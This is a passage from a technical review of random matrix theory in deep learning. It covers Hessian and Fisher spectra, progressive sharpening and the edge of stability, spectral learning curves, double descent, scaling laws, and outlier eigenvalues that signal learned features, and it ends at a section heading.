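These assumptions are unnecessary for models with a single layer of weights. In *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, Liao and Mahoney (2021) studied Hessians of the form (1/m) XDXᵀ, where the diagonal matrix D contains the loss's second derivative on each example and so depends on the data X. For standard Gaussian inputs, the bulk is the same as if D were independent of X, but the dependence can create an extra outlier. One example was phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector w* from the squares (w*·x)², with 800 parameters and 6,000 examples. Many eigenvalues were negative, and the top eigenvector correlated with w*. Treating D as independent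 of X would give the right bulk here but miss this eigenvector.

*A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) calculates the Hessian's spectrum at the minima that training reaches, for a network with a few hidden neurons that learns from a teacher network of the same kind. The spectrum's Stieltjes transform solves a cubic equation, and the predicted bulk closely matches the one found after gradient descent, except for a small discrepancy in one phase of the model. The calculation does not cover a few outliers, whose eigenvectors point towards the teacher's weights.

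### The Fisher information matrix

Pennington and Worah's *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network* (2018) derives H₀ from the network itself instead of assuming it is a Wishart matrix. For a squared loss, H₀ equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change when its parameters do. The network has n inputs, n hidden neurons and n outputs, with Gaussian weights in both layers, and H₀ is an average over infinitely many Gaussian inputs.

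The limiting spectrum depends on η, ζ and η′ = E[f′(z)²], the average called a in the NTK formula. Its smallest eigenvalue is η − ζ, and its largest is

½[η + η′ + 6ζ + √((η′ − η)² + 64ζ²)].

Pennington and Worah measured conditioning by the mean of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the mean eigenvalue. This ratio is 1 if all eigenvalues are equal. The table uses η = 1.

| Activation function | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Conditioning ratio |
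|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Rescaled error function | 0.09 | 7.51 | 2.36 |
| Shifted ReLU | 0.27 | 6.38 | 1.74 |
| Best possible | 0.92 | 2.25 | 1.11 |

In the linear network, half the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because one can multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the output. Every nonlinear function removes this degeneracy. The best function is a quadratic polynomial with ζ = 1/13, so the optimum is close to but not at ζ = 0. Pennington and Worah warn that this polynomial may be too unstable to use because it grows so fast.

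To test whether the conditioning ratio affects training, they started networks of width 128 at the weights that had generated the targets, added a little noise to the targets, and measured how much one optimally sized gradient step reduced the loss. Within two families of activation functions, the reduction closely tracked the ratio. This comes close to testing their 2017 conjecture about training speed, but one step from nearly correct weights is weak evidence about a full training run from random weights.

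### Hessians of real networks

Measured Hessians differ from all these predictions. Their spectra have a large peak near zero and a few large outliers. *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning* (Baskerville, Granziol and Keating, 2021) points out that the remaining bulk fits neither the semicircle nor the Marchenko–Pastur law, even after one accounts for the outliers separately.

Some of the peak at zero arises because the batch is small relative to the number of parameters. H₀ has one eigenvalue per parameter, and one of the networks in that paper had 20,060 parameters, but with a batch of 64 images and ten classes at most 640 of the eigenvalues can be nonzero. The Fisher calculation has no such peak because it averages over unlimited data.

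The outliers are harder to explain. Simon and colleagues credit Papyan with linking them to the classes in the data. Other work traces them to a few dominant directions in the inputs. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a network's depth can separate the outliers from the bulk without any imbalance in the data. These explanations could all be true, since a deep network can amplify small differences between classes.

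Random matrix theory does better at a much finer scale. Baskerville and colleagues rescaled the eigenvalues so that neighbours were on average a distance of 1 apart, and compared the gaps δ with the Wigner surmise,

p(δ) = (πδ/2) exp(−πδ²/4).

This formula describes symmetric random matrices very accurately, whatever the overall density of their eigenvalues. Its main feature is that eigenvalues repel each other, so fewer than 1% of gaps are shorter than 0.1, compared with about 10% if the eigenvalues were independent. The measured gaps matched the formula for small fully connected networks on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a network that predicted bicycle rentals from 13 features. Baskerville and colleagues had to discard eigenvalues that were zero to machine precision to get this agreement, and these made up 29% to 40% of the total in one network.

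The match was equally good before and after training, so the spacings do not show what a network has learned. They also cannot support Pennington and Bahri's count of negative eigenvalues, which depends on the overall density of eigenvalues. The match may have exceptions. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) reports repeated eigenvalues in the Hessians of individual layers, whereas a Wigner matrix with Gaussian entries has repeated eigenvalues with probability zero.

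### Sharpness rises until it reaches the limit

The Hessian spectrum at initialization is a poor predictor of which learning rates will remain stable during training. Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness, or largest Hessian eigenvalue, while training on the full dataset at every step. It usually rose, a tendency called progressive sharpening. In a standard convolutional network (VGG) trained on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, which lowered the largest stable learning rate from about 0.32 to 0.0009.

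With ordinary learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/s long before training ends. Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of s = 0.01. When the sharpness passed 2/s = 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic loss. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started rising again and stopped near 300. Training can avoid this regime but is then slower, taking 3,700 steps instead of 1,000 in one comparison.

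Simon and colleagues describe the standard explanation for the plateau, due to Damian and colleagues. As the weights bounce across a steep valley, the third derivative of the loss pushes them, on average, towards places where the valley is wider. The sharpness drops below 2/s, the oscillations shrink, and sharpening resumes. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives an equation for the top eigenvalue in which the oscillations limit its growth in this way. Gradient flow has no oscillations to limit the sharpness, which is consistent with the very high sharpness of the VGG network.

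The cause of the rise in sharpness is less clear, but it seems to lie in the model and the task rather than the optimizer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three small architectures on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates. They multiplied each learning rate by the optimizer's gain, the factor by which it amplifies a steady gradient. The sharpness curves of all ten then nearly coincided until each reached its own edge. With standard momentum of 0.9, for instance, the gain is 10, and Cohen and colleagues' formula puts the edge at 3.8/s. At the same effective learning rate, gradient descent with momentum is therefore stable up to 19 times the sharpness at which plain gradient descent becomes unstable.

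Lee and Lee also found that at low learning rates, the sharpness ended below its initial value. All runs had 200,000 steps, so those with the lowest learning rates covered only the start of training, where Cohen and colleagues had also seen the sharpness dip briefly. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Wide networks sharpen less because they are closer to the lazy regime.

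### What second-order models explain

A linearized network cannot sharpen, because its J never changes. Agarwala and colleagues therefore studied the next simplest case, a model whose outputs are quadratic in its parameters. Its second derivatives form a constant array Q, and under gradient flow (leaving out factors of m)

de/dt = −JJᵀe and dJ/dt = −Q(Jᵀe, ·).

The residuals change the Jacobian, and the Jacobian controls how fast the residuals shrink, as in the first section's network with two weights.

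Suppose e, J and Q all start as independent random numbers. Agarwala and colleagues proved that, in the proportional limit, the largest NTK eigenvalue initially has zero average rate of change but a positive average acceleration, equal to the eigenvalue times the variance of the residuals. Q has no preferred sign, so first-order effects in Q cancel on average, but second-order effects do not. Larger initial errors therefore produce more sharpening. This happens even though the model has no layers, activation functions or structured data.

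Their account of the edge uses only two parameters and one example. They proved that when Q has eigenvalues 1 and −κ, with κ small and positive, suitable starting points lead to a final curvature λ just below 2/s. The calculation follows every second step, which removes the oscillation. With y = sλ − 2, the residual e changes by about 2ye over two steps, and y settles near −κ/2, so for κ = 0.005 training ends at sλ ≈ 1.9975. If the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, as in a linear network with one hidden layer and one example, a model that starts far below the edge never reaches it.

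In a tanh network on CIFAR-10, the two-step rule for the residual along the top eigenvector fitted very well, and Q barely changed over 700 steps at the edge. The rule for the curvature did not hold. Agarwala and colleagues also replaced a smaller network with its quadratic expansion. An expansion around the initial weights matched the early curvature but did not reproduce the sharpening. An expansion around later weights reproduced the first crossing of 2/s but not the size or timing of the oscillations that followed. So the quadratic model explains why sharpening is common and how a network can stay near the edge, but it cannot predict from the initial weights how sharp a real network will become. According to Simon and colleagues, there are proofs of progressive sharpening for deep linear networks but still no quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear ones.

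Sharpening can also come from the loss function. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a very small ReLU network can rise at every step until it passes 2/s, even though no neuron switches on or off for any input. The logistic loss curves most where the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and training moves the predictions for some examples towards that point.

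### Small batches bring back the whole spectrum

Most training uses a small random batch of B examples at each step, which changes both the sharpening and the limit. *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability* (Agarwala and Pennington, 2024) built the quadratic model's Q from random matrices, with more weight on the large NTK eigenvalues. Small batches made the curvature rise faster at first and then level off sooner, and the slowdown was strongest for the largest eigenvalues.

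They also found that batch noise can make training unstable when every eigenvalue is below 2/s. For a linearized model with squared loss, the noise grows without limit if a quantity K exceeds 1, where

K ≈ (s/B) Σ λ/(2 − sλ),

and the sum runs over the eigenvalues of the NTK divided by the number of examples. With B = 5, five eigenvalues at half the full-batch limit (sλ = 1) are enough to bring K to 1. If all the eigenvalues are far below 2/s, K is about s/(2B) times their sum, so thousands of small eigenvalues can matter as much as one outlier. In Agarwala and Pennington's experiments with real networks and small batches, K settled near 1, much as the sharpness settles near 2/s in full-batch training.

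## Turning a fixed spectrum into a learning curve

If a network's features stay fixed during training, then training is linear regression on those features. In a random feature model, the features are the hidden layer's outputs, and in the lazy regime they are the gradients of the network's output. If we also know how the target lines up with the eigenvectors, the whole spectrum, not just its largest eigenvalue, determines how the loss falls throughout training.

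### The loss as a weighted average

Let λₖ be the eigenvalues of the features' kernel matrix on the training examples, divided by m. For a network in the lazy regime, this is the NTK divided by m. Let cₖ be the component of the initial residuals along the kth eigenvector. Gradient flow multiplies cₖ by exp(−λₖt), and squaring doubles the exponent, so the training loss is proportional to

L(t) = Σ cₖ² exp(−2λₖt).

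For a large matrix, the sum becomes an integral of exp(−2λt) over the spectrum, weighted by how much of the target lies along each eigenvector. In ordinary linear regression with independent inputs of variance 1, the same formula gives the error on new data. That error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights, so cₖ is the component of the initial weight error along the kth eigenvector.

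The weights matter as much as the eigenvalues. For the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum at c = n₀/m = 1/4, the squared error left at t = 1 ranges from 1% to 61%, depending on the target's direction. If the target is spread evenly over the eigenvectors, 20% remains.

### A target spread evenly over the modes

If the true weight vector points in a random direction, its squared components cₖ² along the eigenvectors are roughly equal. The remaining squared error is then the unweighted average of exp(−2λt) over the spectrum, as Bordelon and Pehlevan show for noiseless regression.

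At c = 1, with as many examples as inputs, we can do the integral exactly. The substitution λ = 2 + 2cos θ turns the Marchenko–Pastur density into (1 − cos θ)/π on the interval from 0 to π, and the average becomes

exp(−4t)[I₀(4t) + I₁(4t)],

where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. For large t this is close to 1/√(2πt), or about 0.40/√t. The power law arises because the density grows like 1/√λ near zero. At time t, the modes with eigenvalues below about 1/t are still unlearned, and they make up a fraction of order 1/√t.

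At c = 1/4, no eigenvalue lies below 0.25, so the error falls like t^(−3/2) exp(−0.5t). At t = 1, the remaining error is 0.39 for c = 1 and 0.20 for c = 1/4. By t = 10, it is 0.13 for c = 1 and 0.0002 for c = 1/4.

For a finite matrix, the learning curve eventually departs from the power law. With n₀ inputs and n₀ examples, the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 1/n₀², so the decay becomes exponential once t is comparable to n₀².

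### Noise and early stopping

Small eigenvalues do more harm when the targets contain noise. If the true signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ², the error on new data, apart from the noise in the new targets themselves, is

∫ ρ(λ) [exp(−2λt) + cσ²(1 − exp(−λt))²/λ] dλ.

The first term is the signal not yet learned, and the second is the noise already fitted. For c < 1, the error ends at σ²c/(1 − c), which is σ²/3 for c = 1/4 and 9σ² for c = 0.9. For c > 1, Bordelon and Pehlevan's result is 1 − 1/c + σ²/(c − 1), where 1 − 1/c comes from directions the data do not span. The final error therefore peaks at c = 1, where it is infinite.

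That peak takes time to form. At c = 1, the unlearned signal falls as 0.40/√t while the fitted noise grows as 0.66σ²√t. With σ² = 0.01, the error reaches a minimum of about 0.10 near t = 60 and then rises without limit. Stopping early avoids the peak because training has not yet fit the noise along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

### Double descent in a random feature model

In linear regression, adding a parameter also means adding an input variable. In a random feature model, increasing the width n₁ adds parameters without changing the data. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the model's test error in the proportional limit for ridge regression on inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere.

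As the width grows, the error falls, then rises to a peak at n₁ = m, where the model can first fit every training example. The error then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Without a penalty, the peak is infinite even if the labels contain no noise. With a fixed penalty, the error in the plotted cases was always lowest at widths far larger than the number of examples. With the best penalty for each width, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily as the width grew.

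The spectrum of the features was already known from Pennington and Worah's work, but Mei and Montanari point out that the spectrum alone does not determine the test error, which also depends on the singular vectors. They obtained the missing information from the log-determinant of a larger block matrix that contains the features, their overlaps and the data. Differentiating the log-determinant with respect to its parameters gives the traces that make up the test error.

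They also tested the prediction that the nonlinear part of a target acts as noise. With 100 inputs and 300 examples, they trained ReLU features on three targets with the same linear part, x₁. One had added noise of variance 0.5, and the other two each had a quadratic term of the same variance instead. The three error curves nearly coincided at all widths.

Another of their findings is that very wide models sometimes do best with no penalty at all. By the linear-plus-noise equivalence, the kernel of a very wide random layer is approximately

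ζXᵀX/n₀ + (η − ζ)I.

The identity matrix acts exactly like a ridge penalty, so a wide layer with no explicit penalty performs linear ridge regression with a built-in penalty of (η − ζ)/ζ. The best penalty for linear regression is the ratio of noise to signal, where the noise includes the nonlinear part of the target. If the built-in penalty exceeds this ratio, adding any explicit penalty increases the error.

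The critical signal-to-noise ratio is therefore ζ/(η − ζ), or about 2.75 for ReLU. Mei and Montanari's formula for it looks more complicated and appears to depend on the number of examples, but it simplifies to this expression. (Their formal proposition prints the two cases the wrong way round. Their abstract and discussion have them right.)

### The same eigenvalues can give different curves

The failure of eigenvalues to determine the test error is easiest to see when the random features are linear. Bordelon and Pehlevan study features AΨ, where A is a fixed random matrix and Ψ contains the data. The error in the effective weights then obeys

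dh/dt = −(AᵀA/n₁)(ΨΨᵀ/m)h.

Both factors are symmetric, but their product generally is not, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. Two error components can therefore partly cancel at the start. If one decays faster, the cancellation ends and the total error grows. A symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues cannot produce this growth. The training loss always falls, because the residuals on the training examples evolve under a symmetric matrix.

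Test error is scaled so that predicting zero gives an error of 1. For independent inputs, half as many examples as inputs, and no label noise, the test error after infinite training is as follows.

| Neurons per input | Final test error |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | Infinite |
| 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| Infinitely many | 0.5 |

At the peak, where n₁ = m, the error grows as √t. Averaging the predictions of many models, each with its own features and dataset, reduces the final error there to 0.25. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore attribute the peak entirely to variance. Mei and Montanari find that the bias diverges too, but they define bias differently. They average only over the label noise, so any error due to one particular draw of features and inputs counts as bias.

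### Descents over time

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) solves gradient flow for nonlinear random features at every time t. It expresses the test error as a combination of single and double integrals over spectral densities, which are found by solving ten algebraic equations numerically. The double integral contains exp(−(u + v)t) for pairs of eigenvalues u and v, because the error on new data depends on how different modes overlap. The derivation assumes without proof that certain random quantities approach their averages in large networks, but simulations agree closely with the results.

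With shifted ReLU, three examples per input and a small penalty, the double descent peak at n₁ = m appears only late in training. Between about t = 1 and t = 10, the test error near n₁ = m is lower than at the end of training, and it has a dip where the peak later forms. In much wider networks, the test error falls in two steps separated by a long plateau. The second step comes long after the training error has stopped changing.

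Some settings produce a double descent in time. With six neurons and three examples per input, noisy labels, large initial last-layer weights and a small penalty, the test error falls, rises into a broad bump and falls again. The bump is visible only on a logarithmic time axis, so a run that stops during the rise would look like ordinary overfitting. Bodin and Macris note that the curve resembles measurements by Nakkiran and colleagues on deep networks. Their model shows that fixed features can produce such a curve, but not that the deep networks behaved this way for the same reason.

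Varying the number of examples can produce two peaks, at m = n₀ and m = n₁. Both tend to be visible only when the activation function is nearly linear. The peak at m = n₀ seems to form earlier in training.

### The neural tangent kernel and a third descent

"Triple descent" also refers to a different phenomenon that involves the full NTK. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, studied a network with one hidden layer, whose kernel is the sum of one part from the first-layer weights and another from the second-layer weights. The first part has rank at most n₀n₁, so it can reach full rank when the total number of parameters p is about m. The second has rank at most n₁, so it needs about m neurons to reach full rank. If n₀ is comparable to m, p is then of order m².

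They tested this with 24,000 examples, 3,000 inputs and a smooth activation function. The test error peaked at about 8 neurons, where the number of parameters p roughly equals the number of examples m. It had a smaller bump near 24,000 neurons, or 72 million parameters. The bump is small because the first-layer part of the kernel contains a multiple of the identity, which again acts as a ridge penalty. Reducing the initial second-layer weights shrinks that part of the kernel, and when they did this, the bump grew into a sharp peak.

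A ReLU network with 750 inputs, trained by ordinary gradient descent on 6,000 examples, also showed both features. Its error differed noticeably from the kernel prediction at moderate widths, because the NTK changed during training, but the gap narrowed as the width grew.

In the proportional limit, we can find the test error from quantities measured on the training set. If the network's initial output is subtracted and the ridge penalty is γ, then

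test error = training error / (average of γ/(λ + γ))² − σ²,

where the average runs over the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The right-hand side, apart from σ², is an older statistical estimate called generalized cross-validation. The training error contributes the information about the target that the eigenvalues lack.

This theory predicts that the test error of very wide networks falls as 1/m when the labels are noisy and as 1/m² when the target is linear and free of noise.

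### Stochastic gradient descent without small steps

All these curves assume gradient flow. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding curve for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that uses one randomly chosen example per step. Older approximations replaced SGD with a continuous random process, but were accurate only for very small learning rates or very short times. The approximation in this paper becomes more accurate as the problem gets larger, with the learning rate held fixed.

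One unit of time is m steps. With a constant learning rate s, no penalty, and the data scaled so that the eigenvalues λₖ of XXᵀ are of order 1, the training loss solves

L(t) = L_flow(st) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − u) L(u) du, with K(t) = (s²/m) Σ λₖ² exp(−2sλₖt).

The first term is the gradient flow loss. The integral adds up the noise from earlier steps. Noise enters at time u in proportion to the loss at that time, then decays in each mode at that mode's own rate. A similar equation gives the test error, or any other quadratic function of the weights.

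Integrating K over all time gives κ = (s/2m) Σ λₖ, the small-eigenvalue form of the stability limit for batch noise in the previous section. If κ is below 1, the loss settles at the gradient flow value divided by 1 − κ. If every example has length 1, then κ = s/2, and a learning rate of s = 1 doubles the final training loss relative to gradient flow. If gradient flow can fit the data perfectly, the SGD loss also reaches zero, because the noise disappears along with the loss.

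The theorem allows the number of examples to be a power of the input dimension, so it covers more than the proportional limit. It requires that no single training example dominate an eigenvector and that the targets not line up too closely with individual examples. In simulations with 0.9 examples per input, Paquette and colleagues trained ten times at each size. As the size grew, the runs varied less and their curves approached the predicted one.

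### Power-law spectra and scaling laws

Real data rarely have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum. Suppose instead that the kth eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−a), and that the part of the target beyond the first k modes has variance proportional to k^(−b). At time t, training has learned the modes with λₖt > 1, which are roughly the first t^(1/a). The remaining error is therefore of order t^(−b/a). With only m examples, training can learn about the first m modes and leaves an error of order m^(−b). Bordelon and Pehlevan combine the two limits as

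L ≈ C₁t^(−b/a) + C₂m^(−b),

which has the same form as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws that researchers fitted to language models. When each step uses fresh data, m no longer limits the error, but a random feature model with n₁ neurons levels off at an error of order n₁^(−b).

We can now calculate how to divide a computing budget between width and training time. If the compute required is proportional to n₁t, the best choice balances the two errors, so t grows as n₁^a. The width should grow as the budget to the power 1/(1 + a), and the error falls as the budget to the power −b/(1 + a). For a = 1.5 and b = 0.75, ten times the budget allows a model 2.5 times as wide, trained for 4 times as long, with half the error.

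This calculation leaves out SGD noise and the way random features distort the spectrum. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes both. It analyses a model whose three parameters are data complexity, target complexity and the number of model parameters, trained by SGD on a stream of new examples. It finds four phases, with three further subphases, that differ in whether model capacity, optimizer noise or the embedding of the features limits the loss. Each phase has its own exponents and its own rule for the best model size, which the paper derives by proof and checks numerically. The spectrum alone therefore doesn't determine the scaling exponent, even in a model with fixed features.

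Bordelon and Pehlevan's 2026 review extends the approach to models with random features and small batches. In their equations, a smaller batch increases the variance of the loss curve but does not change the average prediction. These models explain how power laws in the data become power laws in the loss, but they take a and b as given, so they do not explain why language or images would have such spectra.

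### Why fixed features need too many examples

The main objection to these learning curves is that the eigenvectors depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs, but not on the labels. This makes some simple targets very hard to learn.

For n₀-dimensional inputs with no preferred direction, a standard kernel gives all polynomials of degree k the same eigenvalue, of order n₀^(−k). The number of these polynomials grows as n₀^k, and there are about 170,000 cubic ones when n₀ is 100. The number of examples and the training time needed to learn them also grow as n₀^k. The learning curve therefore descends in stages, one for each degree, and the higher-degree parts of the target act as noise until their own stage.

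Suppose the target is He₃(u·x), a cubic function of a single unknown direction u. Describing u takes only 100 numbers, but the kernel cannot favour cubic functions of u·x over other cubic functions, so it needs on the order of 170,000 examples or more. A network that trains its hidden weights can turn them towards u and then fit a function of one variable. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that such networks need fewer examples than kernel methods when the target depends on only a few directions.

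An experiment by Chizat and colleagues illustrates the difference between fixed and learned features. They trained a student ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons to match a teacher network with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weight vectors grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. A theory with fixed features can describe the second run, but it can't explain how the student found the three directions in the first.

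Simon and colleagues cite recent work in which feature learning improves the scaling law itself, so predictions from the spectrum at initialization can underestimate how quickly performance improves with scale. Adding more neurons to a lazy network does not fix this, because even an infinitely wide one has the same fixed bias toward some functions over others.

### Where the linearized picture still applies

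The objection is weaker when useful features exist before training. If we freeze a pretrained network and train only a new last layer, the features are fixed, so the training loss formula is exact for gradient flow with squared loss. The case is less clear when we fine-tune all the weights, but the near-linear fine-tuning of language models mentioned in the first section is plausible because the weights may need to move only a little to adapt the pretrained features.

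When fine-tuning is nearly linear, the relevant kernel is the NTK at the pretrained weights, and one has to measure its eigenvalues and the target's components along its eigenvectors. The near-linearity supports using the procedure that turns a spectrum into a learning curve, but not using the random-weight spectra from the earlier sections.

Fixed kernels can also do well without pretraining. Adlam and Pennington cite experiments in which NTK regression was competitive with neural networks on small datasets. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory can accurately predict the average test error of linearized networks once it accounts for the structure of the input data. So when such a prediction fails for a fully trained network, the most likely reason is that the features changed during training.

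## Detecting learned features as eigenvalues outside the bulk

Training changes a layer's features by adding updates to its random initial weights. If the updates point in only a few directions, the trained weight matrix is a large random matrix plus a low-rank signal. If the signal's strength exceeds a threshold known as the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, it produces an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector partly points along the signal. Otherwise, the spectrum looks like pure noise.

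### Where the threshold comes from

Let W = W₀ + θuvᵀ be an n₁ × n₀ matrix, where the entries of W₀ are independent with variance σ²/n₀, u and v are unit vectors that don't depend on W₀, and θ is the strength of the signal uvᵀ. (Over many training steps the signal comes to depend on W₀, which the next section covers.) Without the signal, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with upper edge σ²(1 + √r)², where r = n₁/n₀.

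With the signal, WWᵀ = B + ssᵀ. The matrix B comes from the part of W₀ perpendicular to v and has the same bulk as before. The vector s = Wv contains the signal and whatever noise happens to lie along v, so its squared length is about θ² + rσ². Suppose x is an eigenvector of the sum, with an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk. Then (λI − B)x = s(s·x). Solving for x and taking the inner product with s gives

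1 = sᵀ(λI − B)⁻¹s ≈ (θ² + rσ²) G(λ).

The Stieltjes transform G of the bulk appears in the equation because s has no preferred alignment with the eigenvectors of B. Above the edge, G falls steadily from a finite maximum towards zero, so the equation has a solution only if θ² + rσ² is large enough. This condition simplifies to θ > σr^(1/4).

For σ = r = 1, the edge is at 4, G(4) = 1/2, and the threshold is θ = 1. Above the threshold, the outlier is at (θ + 1/θ)², and the squared overlap between its eigenvector and u is 1 − 1/θ². A signal with θ = 2 gives an outlier at 6.25 and a squared overlap of 0.75. With θ = 0.9, the largest eigenvalue stays at 4 and its eigenvector has no overlap with u in the large-size limit. The largest singular value of the noise alone is 2, but a signal just over half that size still produces an outlier because the noise along v adds to it.

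### A linear student and a rank-one teacher

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, followed this transition during training. In their solvable model, a student with output Wx learns to match a teacher with output uvᵀx, using squared loss and unlimited Gaussian data. Each gradient step moves the weights a fraction s of the way to the teacher, where s is the learning rate. After t steps,

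W(t) = (1 − s)ᵗ W(0) + [1 − (1 − s)ᵗ] uvᵀ.

Training shrinks the noise and strengthens the signal at the same time. Putting both into the threshold shows that an outlier appears once

(1 − s)ᵗ < 1/(1 + σr^(1/4)).

With σ = r = 1 and s = 0.1, the noise must fall below half its initial size, which happens at t ≈ 6.58, so the outlier first appears at step 7.

| Step | Signal strength | Noise level | Bulk edge | Outlier | Squared overlap with u |
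|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | None | 0 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.130 | None | 0 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.486 | 0.702 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.059 | 0.801 | 0.98 |

The largest eigenvalue is still falling when it separates from the bulk, but the edge of the bulk is falling faster. At step 7 the gap is under 1%, and random variation in the largest eigenvalue would hide it in a matrix with a few hundred rows. Larger initial weights delay the separation. With σ = 10, the outlier appears only at step 23.

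The student's squared error falls by 19% at every step, both before and after the outlier appears at step 7. In this model, learning begins at the first step but becomes visible in the spectrum only when the outlier appears.

Park and colleagues use the threshold to map which learning rates and initial scales train well. They favour learning rates large enough to produce an outlier after one step (above 1/2 for σ = r = 1) but below 1, beyond which the weights overshoot the teacher. By their formulas, the noise still shrinks and the overlap tends to 1 at learning rates between 1 and 2. Any alignment gained is therefore temporary only above 2, where training diverges, although they describe it as temporary everywhere above 1.

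A finite dataset also puts an upper limit on the learning rates that produce an outlier. The sample covariance of the inputs is no longer the identity, so a large step amplifies the initial noise in some directions while strengthening the signal. With as many examples as input dimensions, the outlier exists only for an intermediate range of learning rates, and this range widens as the number of examples grows. Simulations with 12,800 × 25,600 weight matrices matched the predicted positions of the outlier.

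### Nonlinear students and photographs of faces

When student and teacher both apply an activation function to their outputs, Park and colleagues can calculate only the first step. For ReLU it is approximately

W(1) = (1 − s/2) W(0) + (s/4) uvᵀ.

The signal now grows at half the rate at which the noise decays. For σ = r = 1, an outlier appears after one step only if s > 4/3, compared with s > 1/2 in the linear model. In simulations of tanh and ReLU students over 75 steps, the boundaries calculated for the first step still separated good settings from bad ones fairly well. As in the linear model, the region with an aligned outlier grew during training.

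For their test on real data, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer for 300 epochs to predict people's ages from UTKFace photographs. Since no teacher matrix exists for this task, they compared the leading singular vectors of the first layer between runs with different random starts. If training picks up a signal from the data, these vectors should agree across runs. In the region of learning rates and initial scales with low test error, groups of leading vectors agreed far more than expected by chance. With small learning rates and large initial weights, the agreement stayed at chance level.

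At learning rates slightly too high for good training, the top vector also agreed across runs, but it closely resembled the first principal component of the photographs. It reflected how faces vary in general and had little to do with age. Agreement between runs therefore shows that the data shaped the weights, but this can happen without the labels. The experiment supports the overall picture, but it did not compare any outlier's position with a predicted threshold.

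### Outliers that sink back into the bulk

In the solvable model above, the targets contain no noise, and with a learning rate below 1, an outlier remains once it appears. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, found that noisy targets and uneven inputs can make an outlier disappear. They trained a square weight matrix A by gradient flow on the outputs of a teacher θvvᵀ plus Gaussian noise, and tracked the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ, which are easier to calculate over time than the singular values of A.

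The data matrix in the model has only two distinct singular values. In the main example, half of the singular values are 1 and half are 0.1. Learning speed is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the network learns the directions with the smaller value 100 times more slowly. The noise it eventually fits in a direction is inversely proportional to the singular value, so these slow directions end up with ten times as much noise. The fast directions reveal the teacher early on. Much later, the noise in the slow directions widens the bulk until it covers the outlier.

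The signal strength needed for an outlier therefore first falls and then rises during training. With as many examples as inputs, its minimum is 1.69, and solving the equations for infinite time gives a required strength of about 6.6. A teacher of strength 6 lies between these values, and in simulations with 500 × 500 matrices its outlier emerged and later rejoined the bulk. If all input directions have the same size, the required strength falls steadily to 0.71, so an outlier that has emerged never disappears.

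Coeurdoux and colleagues proved the equations for the bulk and the condition for an outlier. They conjecture that in every case an outlier either never appears, appears and stays, or appears and later vanishes for good. Numerical scans support this, as does an expansion for nearly even inputs, in which the required strength only falls.

This gives a spectral account of early stopping. While the outlier exists, its eigenvector overlaps the teacher direction v. In the numerical results, the overlap rises to a single peak and falls back to zero, and the best stopping time in this sense is at the peak. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the relation between this stopping time and test error for future work. The teacher signal is still present at late times, but noise hides it. If we knew which directions were fast and looked only at that half of the matrix, the same theory would give a visible outlier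 at late times for any strength above 1.

The effect also occurs with more than two kinds of direction. When singular values were drawn from a power law between 0.1 and 5, teachers of strength 2 and 3 produced temporary outliers, and a teacher of strength 10 produced a lasting outlier. In a two-layer tanh network with a teacher of strength 15, outliers left the bulk of both weight matrices at about t = 0.5 and were gone by t = 20.

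In a small attention layer, the value matrix, which enters the output linearly, behaved like the linear model. The key matrix also developed outliers, but their eigenvectors overlapped the teacher no more than random vectors would. The gradient reaches the key matrix through the softmax and the other random matrices, which turn the update away from v. An outlier therefore shows that training has added structure to the weights, but a separate check is needed to tell whether that structure is related to the task.

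### One gradient step in a nonlinear network

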